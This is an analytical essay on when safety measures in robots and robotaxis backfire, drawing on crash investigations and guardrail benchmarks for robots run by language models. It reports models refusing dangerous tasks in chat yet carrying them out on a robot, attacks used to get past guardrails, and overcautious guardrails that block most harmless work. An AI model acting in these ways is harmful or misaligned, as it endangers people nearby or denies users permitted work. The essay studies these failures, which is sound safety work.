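Several writers on precaution recommend something similar. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a restriction. The OECD recommends "stepwise, scalable and experimental approaches" for uses of hydrogen whose dangers are uncertain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall argues that the more likely a remedy is to produce new evidence, the less evidence people should need before trying it. By that reasoning, a guardrail that records its own mistakes should need less evidence at first than one that doesn't.

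A company with 2,000 delivery robots might fit a guardrail to 200 of them for six months. It would first agree with the city on:

- what the robots record, such as the place and length of every freeze and whether anyone was in danger
- when the guardrail must come off, for example if robots freeze in the road on more than one crossing in 1,000, or twice block an ambulance
- who makes that decision, preferably a named official outside the company
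- what the robots do afterwards, such as running at half speed until engineers fix the fault.

Permission would lapse after six months unless the records supported renewing it. Using a tenth of the fleet reduces the expected gain and the expected loss by the same proportion, so a guardrail expected to do more harm than good across the whole fleet would still be expected to do so in the trial. But a mistake hurts fewer people, and comparison with the other 1,800 robots, which don't have the guardrail, can make a backfire easier to spot. Whether 200 robots and six months are enough depends on how rare the injuries are.

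The conditions should cover lost benefits as well as new harm. Wiener recounts that England made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1853 and voluntary again in 1948, by which time the vaccine was causing more cases of smallpox than the nearly extinct virus. This happened because there was hardly any disease left to prevent, not because the vaccine had become more dangerous. Similarly, a guardrail that suits a robot that navigates poorly could come to cause more harm than it prevents as the robot's navigation improves.

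Withdrawing a measure can also do harm. In March 2021, many European governments paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. *The vicious circle of precaution* (Di Nucci, 2021) argues that the pause undid some of the good of earlier precautions by slowing vaccination. Regulators soon afterwards linked the vaccine to a rare clotting disorder, though Di Nucci had thought there was no evidence of extra clots. The reports deserved attention, but the link alone did not show that a pause would save lives. Similarly, one injury caused by a guardrail may justify an immediate investigation without justifying removing the guardrail from robots that will keep running.

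### Whether anyone will enforce the conditions

Critics of provisional deployment can object that conditions for withdrawal are easy to write and seldom enforced. They can argue that after six months, customers rely on the measure, the engineers who built it have moved to other work, and withdrawing it would look like an admission of fault. The OECD complains that operators and regulators too often replace real precaution with "make believe" steps that follow a procedure but prevent little. This complaint makes the objection plausible, but it is about precaution in general and doesn't show how often people ignore conditions for withdrawal.

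By the inequality, enforcement matters more when a backfire would cause more injuries. Suppose a backfire lasts 3 months if the conditions are enforced and 60 if they aren't. In the first of the two earlier cases, where a backfire adds 20 injuries a month, deploying at once is better if the chance of enforcement is at least about 11%. In the second, where a backfire adds 100 a month, the chance has to be at least about 97%. The objection therefore hardly affects mild measures, but it is nearly decisive against releasing a dangerous one because someone has promised to withdraw it.

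Enforcement can also fail when nobody is negligent. Wiener cites a study of New York hospitals in which about 72% of the injuries caused by treatment did not result from a doctor's error, and blames much of the problem on departments that failed to share information. With a warehouse robot, the site manager may know about the falls, the developer about the software's interventions and the insurer about the claims, while nobody compares these records. A condition such as "withdraw if injuries rise" then has no effect, because no one can see that they have risen.

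Automatic expiry would help, because someone would have to decide to continue the measure rather than to stop it. The software could switch itself off at the end of the trial unless an outside official renewed it. This is reasonable for a warning light, but it would be reckless to switch off a pull-over function and let the car keep driving. For that function, expiry should take the car out of service, which would also give the company a strong reason to deliver its records on time.

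Deciding each case separately also leaves regulators open to pressure. The OECD reports that governments apply the precautionary principle with wide discretion, often in heavily politicised decisions, and a company with good lawyers might persuade regulators to put any override in the category that requires the least evidence. Regulators could limit this by publishing the categories beforehand and basing them on what a measure can physically do rather than on whether it is called a safety feature. Any software that can move or stop the machine by itself would need testing first, unless the developer could show that staff would quickly detect and reverse a backfire.

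## Evidence from stops and fallback manoeuvres in robots and cars

Whether to deploy a safety measure or test it first depends partly on p, the chance that it backfires, and every value of p so far has been invented. Real figures are scarce because few people compare how much physical harm a machine does with and without a given safety measure. The most detailed evidence concerns emergency stops and fallback manoeuvres, which engineers have tested in laboratories and investigators have reconstructed after crashes.

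### Stopping a machine that has to balance

Cutting the power stops a robot arm bolted to the floor but makes a walking humanoid fall. The humanoid can avoid the fall by stopping while keeping its balance, but some danger remains because it needs power, sensors and working software for as long as it stands there, perhaps next to a person. By contrast, the arm stays still even if its computer crashes after the stop.

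In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens reported how far ordinary safety engineering can deal with this problem. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, where it walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the cell. They installed a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone stepping through, across the open side. If someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio. Software on the robot then used its balancing program to bring the robot to a standing halt.

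The equipment that detects the person and sends the stop command consists of certified components, so established methods can give its failure rate. In the Siemens reference design, the switches that cut the power account for about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. These methods can't give a figure for the balanced halt, which relies on the humanoid's balancing software running on a computer with no safety rating, so Ding and colleagues claimed no failure rate for the stop as a whole.

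A humanoid can also stop too abruptly. A hard stop may push the robot further off balance than its software can correct, causing it to fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down first. Making the stop faster to protect someone nearby may therefore make a fall more likely.

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still complete 12 trials without falling about 28% of the time. Ding and colleagues left the rate of needless stops and a full set of stopping distances to a later study.

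The trials show that a balanced halt can work in one small cell, but not how many injuries it would prevent compared with cutting the power. That number also depends on where people are. A falling robot can only hit people within its reach, so cutting the power may be acceptable behind a fence but dangerous in a crowded aisle.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

In March 2026 Sun and colleagues described a monitor for the same model of robot, a neural network that continuously estimates whether the robot could stop safely. A safe stop meant reaching a standing posture without falling, hitting anything or forcing a joint past its limit.

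To train the monitor, they recorded the robot's position and movement while it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. They then simulated a stop from many points in each recording and noted whether the stop succeeded. They did the same with fully simulated runs.

These simulations also provide a rare figure for how often a stop fails. Sun and colleagues sampled the runs at even intervals and found that stops failed when started from about 28% of the moments in simulated runs and 35% of those in runs recorded on the real robot. In simulation, the robot typically didn't fall but hit something with its upper body as it moved into its standing posture, while its legs stayed in place. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

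Those percentages measure how often stops failed, which is different from how often stopping made things worse. A robot that knocks its elbow on a conveyor while stopping may do less harm than one that keeps walking towards a person. The stopping program also didn't account for the robot's surroundings, and one that did would probably fail less often.

The monitor recognised most of the dangerous moments, but its accuracy varied with the conditions:

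| Test | Safe moments recognised | Unsafe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Five new runs on the real robot | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Simulated runs, most cautious setting | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| Simulated runs, floor with more grip | 91.5% | 74.7% |

The monitor is meant to trigger a stop automatically before the robot reaches a state from which it can't stop safely. If it misclassifies a safe moment as unsafe, it could stop the robot needlessly. At the most cautious setting, it misclassified about 38% of safe moments. A robot that stopped that often would hardly be usable, and staff would have a strong reason to switch the monitor off.

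More worryingly, the monitor missed about 25% of unsafe moments on the floor with more grip, compared with 11% in the same test under normal conditions. On this floor, the robot's feet hold where they would normally slip a little, so the robot can tip over when it brakes hard. A company that tuned the monitor on smooth concrete and then laid rubber mats might not realise that the monitor had become less reliable.

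Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, more cautiously say that a monitor trained on data doesn't by itself provide a certifiable failure rate. The cautious view is more convincing, because the 99% comes from simulation and a change of floor made the monitor much less accurate.

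### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together what followed from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
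|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, having only just begun to brake |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again in order to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop the car |
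| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car started moving again because its software had wrongly recorded a side collision, according to the engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The software worked out where an impact had occurred from the last known position of whatever the car had been tracking. The pedestrian was so close to the bumper that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane after a side collision, which the designers treated as less severe than a frontal one. If the software had recorded a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

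The engineers found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The fallback manoeuvre apparently worked as designed but relied on false information. The car reached 7.7 miles per hour and might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel movement hadn't triggered a stop.

Koopman has no doubt that the pull-over made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. The car dragged her as it pulled over, so staying still after the collision would have done less harm. The car had also failed earlier, because it would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

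Koopman also objects to the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a fallback manoeuvre is meant to reach. The industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. Leaving a traffic lane makes another collision less likely, but it is extremely dangerous for anyone under the car. Koopman recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it.

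Robotaxis had repeatedly blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents could have encouraged the designers to make the car clear the road quickly rather than wait. If so, the effort to keep robotaxis from blocking streets contributed to a different safety problem.

### The Waymo cars that waited for confirmation

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at junctions, and Waymo suspended service from that evening until Sunday afternoon.

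Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and reports that they worked well in smaller power cuts. In this larger one, the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams.

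Suppose a team of remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day the cars send 10 a minute, and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 50, the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait seven and a half minutes, probably in the middle of a junction. A test with a few cars would not reveal the problem, because it appears only when many cars need help at once.

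Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, so they could handle such junctions, at least most of the time. But Waymo doesn't report how many cars stalled, so we can't calculate a success rate. It also doesn't report how many crossings needed confirmation, or how often a remote worker prevented a mistake. If the confirmation requests prevented several serious crashes, they could have been worth a large traffic jam.

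Besides the backlog, the power cut may have disrupted the wireless connection to the remote workers, or Waymo may have handled the queue badly, according to the legal scholar Smith in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car at the back could have received permission to move but been unable to.

The confirmation requests contributed to a dangerous situation, but this does not establish that they increased total harm. Neither Waymo nor Axios reports an injury, though San Francisco's mayor said the city had heard that Waymo's cars were blocking some emergency vehicles.

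Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively. This is almost the opposite of Koopman's advice to Cruise, which was to make a car wait for a person before moving. Both changes are sensible. A car that has just hit someone should wait, because moving could kill the person. At a traffic light that has lost power, moving is less dangerous, and a car that stays still may obstruct an ambulance. Someone who tested a rule about waiting in only one of these situations could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

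### The Uber car that didn't brake

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the operator had been streaming a television show and looked up only about a second before the crash.

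Unlike the Cruise car, the Uber car had a safety measure that could have helped but was switched off. While driving, Uber's system disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with the same model of car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

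Uber had also made its system wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, while the system checked the danger or the operator took over. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records Uber's explanation that false alarms might otherwise cause needless and extreme manoeuvres. Regulators have the same concern when they require emergency braking in ordinary cars. The concern was at least plausible in Uber's case, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether false alarms caused any of these collisions.

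Uber's system waited one second after recognising an emergency, then braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the system first detected a woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so only 0.2 seconds remained after the delay. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

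The delay alone probably doesn't explain her death. Uber also limited how quickly the brakes could build up force. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car would still have hit her at 31 to 35 miles per hour if the system had started braking immediately within that limit. Switching off Volvo's braking seems to have mattered more. The lack of an attentive operator also mattered, because one would have had two to four seconds to react, by the NTSB's estimate. Uber had stopped using a second operator in each car about five months earlier.

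People who want safety measures in place quickly can cite this crash because Volvo's emergency braking was available and would probably have saved the woman. Those who want checks first can cite it too, because the delay Uber added to prevent one kind of dangerous manoeuvre held back the brakes in a real emergency.

The crash is strongest as evidence about removing a safety measure. The NTSB concluded that Uber increased the risk by disabling Volvo's system without replacing all its functions. The radar conflict was a real problem, but Uber could have kept its test cars off public roads until engineers solved it. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting commands and left Volvo's braking on.

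Uber had also removed the one-second delay by then and reported no increase in false alarms. That suggests the delay may have been unnecessary, but the evidence is limited. The new tests took place on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour, while the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 45. The software had also changed in other ways.

### From individual cases to a rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a safety measure can cause serious harm. The Cruise crash proves this for pulling over after a collision, and shows how the harm can happen. But it doesn't show that robotaxis would be safer if they never pulled over after one.

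Suppose a fleet of robotaxis pulls over after 1,000 minor collisions a year, and in two of them the car drags someone trapped underneath. Pulling over reduces total harm if it also prevents five equally serious injuries by getting cars out of traffic, but increases it if it prevents only one. Investigators would find the same facts in the two dragging cases either way.

When Cruise recalled its software, it estimated that the problem might recur and cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to documents published by NHTSA. A fleet driving 40 million miles a year could therefore expect between 0.4 and 4 such collisions. Cruise's own record could not have narrowed the range much, because the company had driven only a little over five million miles. The estimate also leaves out any injuries that pulling over prevents, so it cannot show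 whether pulling over prevents more injuries than it causes.

Counting published cases wouldn't show how often pull-over manoeuvres cause harm. Investigators study a pull-over that drags a pedestrian but have no reason to study one that ends safely at the kerb, so the manoeuvre looks more dangerous than it is. On the other hand, some harm may never become public. According to the report Cruise filed, more than 100 employees knew by the next morning that its car had dragged a pedestrian, yet the company didn't point this out in its first meetings with several regulators. Cruise says it tried to show them the full video but poor internet connections interfered. California's vehicle regulator said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

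These biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. The cases therefore can't show that most fallback manoeuvres are harmful, or that harmful ones are rare. A company could get much closer to an answer by recording every time a car pulls over after a collision, including the uneventful ones, and comparing the injuries with those from collisions where similar cars stay where they are.

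Developers can learn from these cases how a fallback manoeuvre can cause harm, even if they don't know how often it does. After the Cruise crash, anyone designing a pull-over manoeuvre has good reason to ask what the car will do if a person is underneath it. They can test this by putting a dummy under a car on a test track, feeding the software a false report of a side collision, and seeing whether the car moves.

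## Evidence from guardrails and safety training in robots run by language models

Researchers have measured how often guardrails stop dangerous tasks and how often they stop harmless ones, rates that crash investigations don't provide. But they have mostly done so in simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

A language model runs a robot by turning an instruction into steps. For example, the model receives the instruction "put the mug in the sink", usually with a camera image or a list of nearby objects. It writes a plan, such as finding the mug, picking it up, going to the sink and putting it down, and control software turns each step into movements. Some models skip the plan and send positions for the robot's gripper directly. A guardrail can act before the model plans, after the plan is finished, or just before each action.

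### Six guardrails on the same simulated robot

In October 2026 Wang and colleagues attached six published guardrails, one at a time, to the same simulated household robot. They gave the robot 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe instructions involving dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. They also applied five known attack methods to the unsafe instructions to test whether the guardrails could withstand deliberate attempts to get past them.

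All six guardrails reduced harm. With GPT-4o as the planner, 47.74% of unsafe episodes ended in the harmful result without a guardrail, compared with 5.75% to 35.55% with one. RoboSafe, which uses a language model to check every action, had the lowest rate, but it also blocked 91% of safe tasks and reduced the share that the robot completed from 64.77% to 11.33%. AgentSpec, which compares each action with fixed rules, prevented the least harm, but it blocked only 3.36% of safe tasks and hardly affected completion.

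Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with another planner, DeepSeek-V3.2. One of the guardrails was EMBGuard, a small model that Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, trained to recognise household hazards. The figures for EMBGuard and Llama Guard are for the versions that read only the instruction:

| Guardrail | What it checks | Unsafe episodes ending in harm | Safe tasks blocked |
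|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9% | – |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 15.1% | 74.9% |
| EMBGuard | The instruction | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard | The instruction | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| MADRA | The instruction | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 31.6% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard prevented nearly as much harm as RoboSafe here while blocking very few safe tasks. A guardrail can therefore prevent more than half of the harm without making the robot useless.

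Adding the robot's camera image to the guardrail's input weakened every tested version of Llama Guard and EMBGuard, with both planners, although it also reduced the number of safe tasks blocked. With GPT-4o, the share of episodes ending in harm rose from 20.1% to 28.6% when Llama Guard checked the image as well as the instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary household objects in the picture make a dangerous request look harmless. An engineer might expect the image to help, so a company could easily have released the camera version as a safety improvement.

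The benchmark is good evidence that guardrails usually reduce the harm they target, but weaker evidence about total harm. Many of the simulated harms, such as breaking a mug in the sink or pouring water on an alarm clock, would not injure anyone. For safe tasks, Wang and colleagues recorded whether the robot finished, but not whether stopping it halfway left something dangerous behind.

### RoboSafe's results in its own paper

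*RoboSafe* (2025), which introduced the guardrail of the same name, used the same simulator and collection of tasks, with much better results. With the guardrail on, robots completed 89% of safe tasks, about 7 percentage points lower than without it. The share of dangerous tasks they carried out fell from 84.11% to 4.78%.

The two papers report roughly similar levels of protection. RoboSafe cut harmful outcomes by 94% in its own paper and by 88% in the benchmark with GPT-4o. Their results differ on safe tasks, which several differences between the tests might explain. RoboSafe's developers ran the guardrail on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Wang and colleagues don't state which model they used. In the developers' tests, the robots chose actions step by step, while in the benchmark the planner wrote out the whole sequence at once. Wang and colleagues may also have set up the guardrail differently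 than its developers would have.

AgentSpec did about equally well in both papers, cutting harmful outcomes by 21% in RoboSafe's paper and by 26% in the benchmark. Robots using it completed nearly as many safe tasks as robots without it. This is consistent with the choice of model explaining much of RoboSafe's inconsistency, because AgentSpec applies rules that people wrote beforehand, whereas RoboSafe has a language model write new checks for each situation.

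A hospital that bought a robot because of the 89% figure might therefore find that the robot refuses most of its work, even if the developers were honest. The figure applies to one guardrail running on one model with certain kinds of planner, and a change to any of these could make it wrong. Whoever has to produce evidence about a guardrail should test it with the model and planner they intend to use, and again when they replace the model.

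### One malicious instruction in a thousand

The benchmark used equal numbers of safe and unsafe instructions, but a real household robot would receive far more safe ones. Suppose that one instruction in 1,000 is malicious and the other 999 are harmless. With GPT-4o as the planner, the robot would cause about 0.48 harms without a guardrail. RoboSafe would reduce that by 0.4199, the difference between 47.74% and 5.75%, and block 91% of the 999 safe tasks. The same calculation for two other guardrails gives:

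| Guardrail | Harms averted per 1,000 instructions | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks blocked per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSafe | 0.42 | 909 | 2,165 |
| AgentSpec | 0.12 | 34 | 275 |
| Llama Guard (instruction only) | 0.28 | 27 | 97 |

Llama Guard averts more harms than AgentSpec and blocks fewer tasks. The choice between Llama Guard and RoboSafe depends on how bad it is to block a task, because RoboSafe averts about 0.14 more harms but blocks 882 more tasks.

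Blocking a task usually just makes the robot less useful, as when a mug goes unwashed. Even 909 blocked tasks would not mean that RoboSafe had backfired if nobody was hurt because of them. A blocked task causes harm only where stopping or refusing is itself dangerous, as it can be for a humanoid in mid-step or a robotaxi at a junction.

The last column of the table shows how often that could happen before the guardrail did more harm than good. RoboSafe would increase total harm if more than one in 2,165 of the tasks it blocked led to a harm as serious as those it prevents. The limit is one in 275 for AgentSpec and one in 97 for Llama Guard. These limits depend on how common malicious instructions are. If only one instruction in 100,000 were malicious, RoboSafe's limit would be about one in 217,000.

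Even that limit may be easy to meet for most household chores. It would be much harder to meet for a robot that fetches an inhaler or helps somebody out of a bath, so the same guardrail could reduce harm in a kitchen but increase it in a care home.

When a guardrail intervenes also matters. Llama Guard can reject an instruction before the robot moves, so it leaves nothing half done. RoboSafe and AgentSpec check actions during the task, when the robot may already have turned on a stove. RoboSafe partly addresses this by tracking actions that need a follow-up, such as turning the stove off, and adding the follow-up to the plan if the robot has skipped it. In its developers' tests on long tasks with dangers of this kind, robots produced safe plans 37% of the time with RoboSafe and 10% without it.

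People can also give dangerous instructions by accident, such as asking a robot to start the microwave without noticing the fork inside. Such requests are probably more common than attacks, and each one that a guardrail catches strengthens the case for using it. Nobody has good figures for how often they occur in real homes, so the calculations above show what a developer would need to measure but don't predict the results.

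### Asking before acting

A guardrail that is unsure about a command can ask a person instead of blocking it. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) built one called SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. A language model lists the hazards in a command, including those that depend on the room or the person the robot is serving. Software matches each hazard to a human-written template that states how to prevent it. Fixed rules then authorise the command, reject it or defer it to a person. If no template fits a hazard, SafeGate defers the command to a person.

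In April 2026, Obi and colleagues reported results on their own set of 230 commands. SafeGate authorised 77 of the 83 safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o, used alone with a prompt, also authorised none of the unsafe commands, but it deferred 48% of the safe ones, which could have made the robot check with someone before fetching a towel from a shelf.

The result is promising, though zero failures in 100 commands is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. SafeGate was also less cautious than GPT-4o with ambiguous commands, deferring only 28% of them compared with 91%. Obi and colleagues ran another 30 scenarios in a simulator, all of them hazardous, and SafeGate blocked every one. A guardrail that blocked everything would have scored just as well, because the test included no safe scenarios.

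SafeGate also keeps monitoring a command after authorising it. If the robot breaks a safety condition, SafeGate halts the robot and rejects every later action, so the planner can't override the halt. But a robot that halted while holding a hot pan, for example, couldn't put the pan down.

#### Recognising danger in a picture

SafeGate's approach works only if the software can tell a dangerous situation from a safe one, which current models often can't. Choi and colleagues, who built EMBGuard, took 329 photographs of real homes and other places and paired each with an action. In one example, a power strip lies beneath a potted plant, so watering the plant is dangerous but moving the power strip away is not.

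General-purpose models tended to treat the presence of a hazard as proof that the action was dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro classed 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. A robot that obeyed it would often refuse to move the power strip, even though moving it would remove the danger.

The larger version of EMBGuard gave fewer false warnings, but it was right about risk only 54.3% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the best model. On a smaller, balanced sample, people were right 85.6% of the time and EMBGuard 50.5%, which is close to chance. Choi and colleagues did not test EMBGuard on a physical robot.

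A warning can also be right that something is dangerous but name the wrong hazard, an error that a count of correct alarms would miss. Choi and colleagues gave planning models warnings from several guardrails and compared the action each planner chose with one that people had recommended. The actions matched 90.4% of the time when the warning named the right type of risk and the right hazard, but only 28.4% of the time when it got both wrong. For example, a planner told that a kettle on a wet sink is a slipping hazard may do nothing about the risk of electric shock.

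#### Putting a cost on each mistake

In November 2026 Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, proposed choosing between acting, asking and refusing according to what each mistake costs. The operator sets the costs, and CATWAY combines them with an estimate of how likely the instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. It then picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Derner used these costs:

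| Robot's choice | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for acting, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, so the robot should ask. With these two possibilities, it should act without asking only if the chance that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

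The costs would change if stopping were dangerous. Suppose the robot is already carrying a hot pan when the instruction arrives, so that a needless question costs 6 and a needless refusal costs 10. If the other costs stay the same, the expected cost is still 2 for acting, but it is now 5.6 for asking and 9 for refusing, so the robot should act. Guardrails with a fixed level of caution can't adjust for this difference, and none of the tests described so far in this section measures the harm of stopping at the wrong moment.

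Derner tested CATWAY with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. None of the six set-ups acted on any of the 142 unsafe instructions. A plain prompt asking the same models whether to act, ask or refuse did almost as well, with one unsafe action in 852 decisions. CATWAY had a clearer advantage in the average penalty for mistakes, which was 0.28 per household instruction compared with 0.83 for the plain prompt. But it acted on only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt, and it needed eleven answers from the model for each decision instead of one.

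A simpler version of the gate, which polled the model ten times and relied on the vote, was less dependable. After Derner tuned it on household instructions, it was so cautious in two of the six set-ups that it never acted on a clear instruction. In the tests for a factory cell and a delivery robot, there were 42 cases where all ten of one model's votes rated the instruction as clear. The votes were correct in every case, but the gate would still have asked a needless question each time.

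All of these results concern decisions that were never carried out. Derner did not run CATWAY on a real or simulated robot, and a script answered its questions. Real people might answer carelessly, particularly if the robot asks them something several times an hour.

### Refusing in chat and complying on a robot

Safety training is supposed to make a separate guardrail less necessary by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests itself. Developers do most of this training, and most of the testing, in chat. In October 2026 Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested whether the refusals carry over when the same model controls a robot. (This is a different team from the one that built the stop monitor for humanoids.)

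The study used five tasks. One was openly violent and involved stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll. The others sounded mundane but were dangerous, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a screwdriver in a toaster. Seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, received the tasks as chat requests and then as instructions for a simulated two-armed robot. Six also ran the real robot.

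The models refused 73% of the requests in chat and between 18% and 25% in the simulator, depending on how they controlled the robot. On the real robot, models that commanded the position of the grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials, and those that commanded the joints refused in 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in chat but none on the real robot.

Missing information explains only part of the gap. Sun and colleagues told the models in text that they were controlling a robot, listed the objects and asked for a plan. The models refused the screwdriver task in 53 of 70 attempts, but they never refused it when they had the same list and actually controlled the simulated robot. On the real robot, models went ahead with the burner task in 174 trials and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited those dangers in chat.

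On the real robot, only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started, usually when its wrist camera showed an object up close. This supports adding a guardrail that checks each action, but the guardrail would have to recognise the object, which some of the models never did.

The study is small, with five tasks and one wording of each, and it measured refusals rather than injuries, but the drop is large and appears in every model. Failure-First had reported a similar problem in robots that added a warning and then obeyed, but it had mostly used much smaller models. Sun and colleagues found the problem in some of the most capable models available.

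The results show that a high score in chat is poor evidence of safety in a robot. They can't show whether safety training made the robots more dangerous, because the study did not include models without it. Some protection clearly remained; for example, models refused the doll task in 70 of 118 trials on the real robot.

Such a score could create the same false confidence as a certificate, for example if a care home stopped supervising its robot because of the score. Sun and colleagues did not look for such cases. A developer could reduce the risk with little effort by reporting refusals on the robot alongside those in chat.

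### Safety instructions in English and Japanese

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that safety instructions can backfire. Failure-First's Hippocratic principle relies on Fukui's finding that these instructions helped in English and did harm in Japanese. The finding is much weaker evidence about robots than that summary suggests.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, simulated groups of ten chatbots living in a residential facility. Over 15 turns, an authority figure increasingly pressured them to accept coercion. Fukui gave none, two, five, eight or all ten of the chatbots about 200 tokens of instructions, always in English, to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. Fukui ran each arrangement 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese, for a total of 150 runs.

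The outcome was an index of "collective pathology" that rose when the chatbots produced more private thoughts or sexual content and fell when they produced more protective speech. Software detected private thoughts from marks such as brackets and asterisks, and the other two from lists of keywords.

In English, groups in which every chatbot had the safety passage scored 1.844 standard deviations lower than groups in which none did, a very large improvement. In Japanese they scored 0.771 standard deviations higher. The Japanese figure is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.064 to 1.923, so the true effect could be close to zero. This first study was exploratory, as Fukui had not registered a prediction beforehand and did not expect the reversal.

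It isn't obvious that the Japanese groups behaved worse, either. Near the end of each run, the authority figure ordered the group to keep silent. Japanese chatbots refused 52% of the time without the safety passage and 74% of the time when all of them had it. Fukui discounts this because they refused in the name of the group and seldom defended a particular person. About 89% of their protective speech appealed to harmony, with or without the passage. That may be a weakness, but a reader who cared mainly about refusals would conclude that the passage had helped.

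A second study extended the experiment to 16 languages and 1,174 runs. Fukui reports that safety instructions had "amplification or null effects" in eight of them. The index rose clearly in Dutch, Italian and French but barely changed in Korean, Chinese and Thai, and the increase across all eight was not statistically significant. People sometimes cite the study as showing that safety instructions backfire in all eight. The difference between these languages and the other eight came entirely from the private thoughts. Sexual content and protective speech responded to the instructions in much the same way in both groups.

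Fukui then tested three families of models. English instructions improved safety in all of them, but the reversal in Japanese occurred in only one model, so it can't be a general property of safety instructions in Japanese.

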